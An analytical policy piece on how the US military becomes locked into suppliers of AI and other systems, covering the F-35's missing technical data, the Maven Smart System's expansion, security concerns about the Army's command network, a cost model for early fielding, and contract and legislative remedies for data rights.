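A contract can create the same dependence without any machine learning. When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, it made the company responsible for the whole system and did not secure much of the technical data that a government depot or a rival company would need to maintain the aircraft. This data includes drawings, repair procedures and software.

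The Government Accountability Office reported in September 2023 that F-35s could fly their missions only about 55% of the time that March, far below the programme's goals. The maintenance problems it listed included a lack of technical data, delays in setting up repair depots and poor training. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that year that failing to obtain the data had been a serious mistake because it gave the contractor a lasting monopoly. He promised not to repeat the mistake with the next fighter.

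The F-35's logistics software, ALIS, was also hard to replace. In January 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS by the end of 2022, but it missed that date.

For a learned model, the equivalent of the missing drawings would be the training images, labels and settings. Government engineers who have only the weights can run the model and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it, and if it fails in snow, they will struggle to find out why.

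### Maven as a standing programme

Maven, the targeting platform that Central Command used against Iran, grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. Google, its main industrial partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir soon took over. The Pentagon could change contractors fairly easily then, probably because the project was new and few units relied on it.

Changing course would be much harder today. The Maven Smart System contract was worth $480 million over five years in May 2024, and a year later its ceiling was nearly $1.3 billion (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). A Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More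 than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

The Pentagon has also given up some of its alternatives to Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. This spares staff from copying detections between screens by hand, but it removes the systems they might have gone back to.

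On 9 March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that by the end of September Maven become a programme of record, meaning a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget. Feinberg said the change would bring rigorous testing and clear responsibility for performance, both of which a tool with 100,000 users should have. Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher who studied Maven's use in exercises, told DefenseScoop that Maven was growing because people like it. But a secure budget makes a programme harder to end. The department has asked for $2.3 billion in 2027 for Maven and a related battle-management platform.

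*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although public money paid for its development. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe tools that let users build their own assistants and functions inside Maven. The more of these they build, the more they would have to rebuild on another platform. Retraining would also take a lot of time. If each of 100,000 users needed three days to learn a new platform, the military would lose 300,000 working days, or about 1,250 person-years.

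Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, has said that the Pentagon will never again be "single-threaded" on one AI model, and Palantir says its software can work with many models. The Pentagon could become free to choose among eight models and still depend on Maven, the one platform that connects them. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon is tolerating a serious known flaw in Maven, so the platform does not yet meet the strict definition of lock-in. But if such a flaw appeared, the Pentagon would have a strong financial reason to tolerate it.

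### A warning about the Army's command network

The US Army found serious flaws in another system, Next Generation Command and Control, while it was still a prototype. The network connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Anduril said it had the prototype working in a field test eight weeks later.

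On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the network as "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the network kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security, including one with 25 severe weaknesses in its code and three that each had more than 200 weaknesses still to be assessed. Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

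Without a log, auditability would have failed because investigators could not have told who had opened a secret file or changed a target's coordinates.

Anduril replied that the memorandum described an outdated version and that engineers had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not answer the criticism of the network as a whole. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memorandum was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. His defence is fair, because prototypes are built partly to expose such faults before thousands of soldiers depend on the system.

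The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, was less welcoming. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation. A conversation may get a fault fixed sooner, but it leaves no record for an inspector or for the next official deciding whether to buy the system.

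The Army has since reported progress. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials say that every application undergoes code scans and that monitoring software isolated one application that behaved unusually during a test. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that soldiers in a July 2026 exercise found the live map of friendly forces useful, but that equipment overheated, connections failed frequently and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards as a backup, which also makes the new system easier to give up.

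The Army's commitment has grown at the same time. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a December 2025 draft of the annual defence act would have withheld half of the network's development money until the Army provided evidence about the network. In March 2026 the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $20 billion for its software, hardware and services. In June it chose Anduril to lead the network's common data layer, which stores information and passes it to the applications. The U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control* explains that the Army had earlier hired Lockheed Martin to build a competing version, partly to increase competition. Lockheed will now help install Anduril's version.

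Choosing one data layer makes sense because divisions have to share information. It also reduces competition for the part of the network that would be hardest to replace later.

### When early fielding is worth the risk

The earlier calculation about being the first to field a system counted the deaths a flaw causes before engineers correct it. Some flaws can't be corrected, so the force has to replace the whole system. The following model illustrates that case with invented numbers.

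Suppose that fielding a system a year early gains the force b, in whatever units it uses to compare costs and benefits. With probability p, a serious flaw emerges, and escaping from the system costs S. Assume for now that a year of waiting would certainly have revealed the flaw, so that the force would have bought something else. Early fielding then pays on average only if

b > p × S

With b = 10 and p = 0.3, the gain from the extra year exceeds the expected loss only if S is below about 33. For a force that owns its data and has kept its old system running, S might be 15, which makes the expected loss 4.5. For a force that has to rebuild its data and retrain everyone, S might be 100. The expected loss would then be 30, three times the gain.

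A force will not pay S, the cost of changing course, if keeping the flawed system costs less. Suppose S is 100 and the flaw does damage worth 8 a year. If the system has five years of service left, the total damage is 40, so the force keeps it. This is lock-in, and the sum uses 40 instead of S. If the system has 20 years left, the damage is 160 and the force should pay the 100.

The assumption that waiting reveals the flaw is often wrong, since some flaws appear only when an enemy looks for them. Let q be the chance that a year of waiting reveals the flaw. A force that waits and finds nothing still fields the system and may have to escape from it later. Waiting therefore saves only p × q × S, and the limit on S rises:

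| Chance that waiting reveals the flaw | Early fielding pays if S is below |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 33 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 25% | 133 |
| 10% | 333 |
| 0% | No limit |

This supports the advocates of speed, because a year of tests that cannot find the flaw only delays the benefits. But the table assumes that the year does nothing to reduce S. Suppose the force uses it to negotiate rights to its data and to find a second supplier. If E is the cost of escape after early fielding and W the cost after waiting, early fielding pays only if

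b > p × (E − (1 − q) × W)

If E = 60, W = 20 and q = 0, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 40 = 12, which exceeds the gain of 10. Waiting is therefore the better choice, even though the tests reveal nothing.

The force can also reduce E by starting small. If one brigade tries the system and keeps its old equipment, E might be only 5, for an expected loss of 1.5. The trial is worthwhile even if the brigade gains only 2 from it, and the rest of the army learns about the flaw before committing.

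### What the purchasing rules leave out

A force's ability to change course after committing to an AI system depends largely on what officials ask for before they sign a contract. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether Pentagon rules specify what they should ask for. It covers the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software, and the related instructions on testing, security, data rights and support.

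Lugo and Davis took two imaginary programmes through the pathway's planning phase, because real programmes are hard to compare when they take years and their documents are often unavailable. One was a targeting aid that combines images, radar and intercepted signals, and runs near the front on computers with poor connections. The other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each, they asked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no usable guidance on five subjects.

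For the flight planner, the rules were generally sufficient. For the targeting aid, only the guidance on testing was explicit, and even there the important detail was in supplementary documents that a busy office might miss. The other four subjects received a rating of "partial":

- **Data:** the rules protect training data and tell officials to plan for rights to it, but do not specify what records of its origin, labels and versions the supplier must deliver.
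- **Traceability:** no required document links each release to the data, weights, software and settings that produced it.
- **Support after fielding:** the rules call for monitoring but do not say how large a decline should lead to retraining or a new approval.
- **Human oversight:** the Pentagon's principles call for it, but no review in the pathway checks that users can actually override the system.

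These gaps would make it harder to change course. If the targeting aid started to confuse lorries with rocket launchers, the army might not have the records to tell which version last worked properly, and another company might be unable to retrain the model because nobody has the labels.

Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the existing pathway. Programmes on this track would have to describe their data in an annex and define in advance what would trigger retraining, a return to an earlier version or a new approval. They would also have to record how each release was made and show how people can override it.

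The ratings are the judgements of one author, who has experience of defence purchasing, and the study does not show what happens in real programmes. A capable office may already write these requirements into its contracts. The study may also overrate the pathway by counting the terms on independent evaluation, updates and the return to earlier versions in a 2025 White House budget office memorandum. That memorandum generally exempts national security systems, which would normally include a targeting aid.

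### Where forces have replaced parts

Hegseth's main protection against technical lock-in is modular open architecture. The best evidence that it works is a case in which a force actually replaced parts, as the US Navy did with its submarine sonars. From the late 1990s the Navy swapped purpose-built processors for commercial ones, then issued new software and hardware every year or two. Outside laboratories and companies competed to supply better algorithms, which the Navy compared on sounds recorded at sea.

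The Air Force's switch between two companies' autonomy software during a drone flight is more recent evidence, although it was a demonstration rather than years of service. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army has required an open architecture for its command network so that any supplier can provide upgrades. The network has more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, and officials expect to drop duplicate applications. The 25th Infantry Division, which tested Lockheed's data layer, will presumably have to move to Anduril's. If the Army published the time and cost of that move, planners would have a real figure for S.

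Other systems have proved harder to move. Toh and Mullins point to cases in which the military depends so heavily on one company that it has little freedom to choose something better. Their example is a Navy cloud system that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure without a rebuild.

A replacement part may fit and still behave differently from the old one. An interface specifies the form of a message, such as "vehicle, tank, 80%", but not how often the message is right. Suppose a staff examines every detection that a model scores at 80% or higher. With the old model, 95% of these detections were correct, so 1,000 of them included 50 errors. The new model is overconfident, and only 80% are correct. Its messages have the same format, but 1,000 of these detections include 200 errors. If each false target takes 20 minutes to examine, the staff has 50 more hours of work.

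The new model may also make different kinds of mistakes. Officers who know that the old model confuses tanks with tractors will watch for that error and may not notice if the new one confuses tanks with fire engines. Language models add a further difficulty, because staff have often adjusted their written instructions to suit one model. Before switching, an army could look for such differences by testing both models on past cases, much as the Navy did with its sonar recordings.

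### Contract terms that lower the cost of leaving

A force can reduce S before it signs, while suppliers are still competing for its business. Each of these terms has a price:

| Term | How it helps the force to leave | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The force owns its data and logs, in a documented format | Another product can use the records, and investigators can read the history | A higher purchase price, plus storage; some suppliers may refuse |
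| Independent evaluators have access to the system | They can find flaws early and compare replacements on the same tasks | Skilled testers, secure computers and protection for the supplier's secrets |
| The force approves updates and can restore an earlier version | A bad update does not force it to leave in a hurry | Later improvements and security repairs, and payment for keeping old versions |
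| A second supplier stays in work | A tested alternative already exists | Smaller orders for each supplier, and two sets of tests and training |
| Units rehearse the replacement | Staff keep the necessary skills and discover what is missing | Exercise time and a temporary loss of capability |

Whether the terms are worth buying depends on the system. Suppose all five cost a total of 6 and reduce S from 80 to 30. If the chance of a serious flaw is 0.3, they save an average of 0.3 × 50, or 15. If the chance is 0.1, they save only 5, which is less than they cost. A force should therefore pay for them in a targeting platform that it expects to keep for 20 years, but probably not in a tool that drafts letters.

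A rehearsal is the most useful of these for planners because it measures S, which they would otherwise have to guess. Once a year, a headquarters could move a week's work to the alternative and count the hours spent, the records lost and the mistakes in orders. The exercise might show that the exported data lack the links between units and depots, which a lawyer reading the contract would probably miss.

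A force can make little use of these rights without people who can exercise them. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain important parts of its AI, especially the data systems, and to accept the inefficiency and initial expense. The Pentagon would also need computers, and a senior official quoted by Harper says it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres that contractors would run.

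### What Congress has done about data and subscriptions

Congress has already prohibited one kind of dependence on contractors. The 2026 defence act, dated 18 December 2025 in AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, bars the Pentagon from paying for missile interception by subscription or per use. Only government employees or members of the armed forces may decide to fire. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) presents the ban as a response to SpaceX and other companies that hoped to own parts of the planned "Golden Dome" missile shield and license them to the government. Such a company could raise its price or restrict the system when the country had no other defence.

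Under the ban, the government must bear the cost of buying and maintaining interceptors that it might have rented. Toh objects that the ban leaves out surveillance and targeting software, including Maven. For intelligence agencies, the same act orders model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary information, but it does not require agencies to use them.

Under existing law, the Pentagon can negotiate for more rights to technical data than a supplier first offers. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants the Senate's defence bill for 2027 to go further by requiring contractors to justify any restriction on that data. The default would become "government-purpose rights", which let the government share data with other companies for government work but not for commercial sale. If the maker of a drone went out of business or raised its prices, a second company could use the drawings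 and software to repair it or build more.

Fifteen trade associations oppose this in their *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* (2026). They predict that some companies will avoid military work or offer older products, and that start-ups will be the most cautious because many depend on a single technology. They also argue that checking each claim before a contract begins would slow purchases by a workforce that the Pentagon has reduced. They add that the government already receives repair manuals with unlimited rights, so the new default would mainly help it set up rival production lines. Robertson (2026) reports in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* that some legal scholars disagree and think the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets.

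The associations are right that the change goes beyond repair, but a force that wants a second supplier needs more than repair instructions. Their warning about start-ups is also plausible, though nobody yet knows how many would stay away. As a compromise, a neutral party could hold the most sensitive data and release them only if the supplier failed to deliver or stopped supporting the system.

The Senate provision might do little for AI. The text that Defense Daily quotes covers "noncommercial products", which would probably leave out frontier models and much of the software that companies also sell to civilian customers. The House version would also apply some of its new checks to commercial products. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not say in its December announcement whether either provision had survived the negotiations.

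Both versions concern what a contractor delivers. A company that rents out access to a model on its own computers delivers the model's answers but keeps its weights and training data, so a force that wants the weights or the data will have to order them in the contract.
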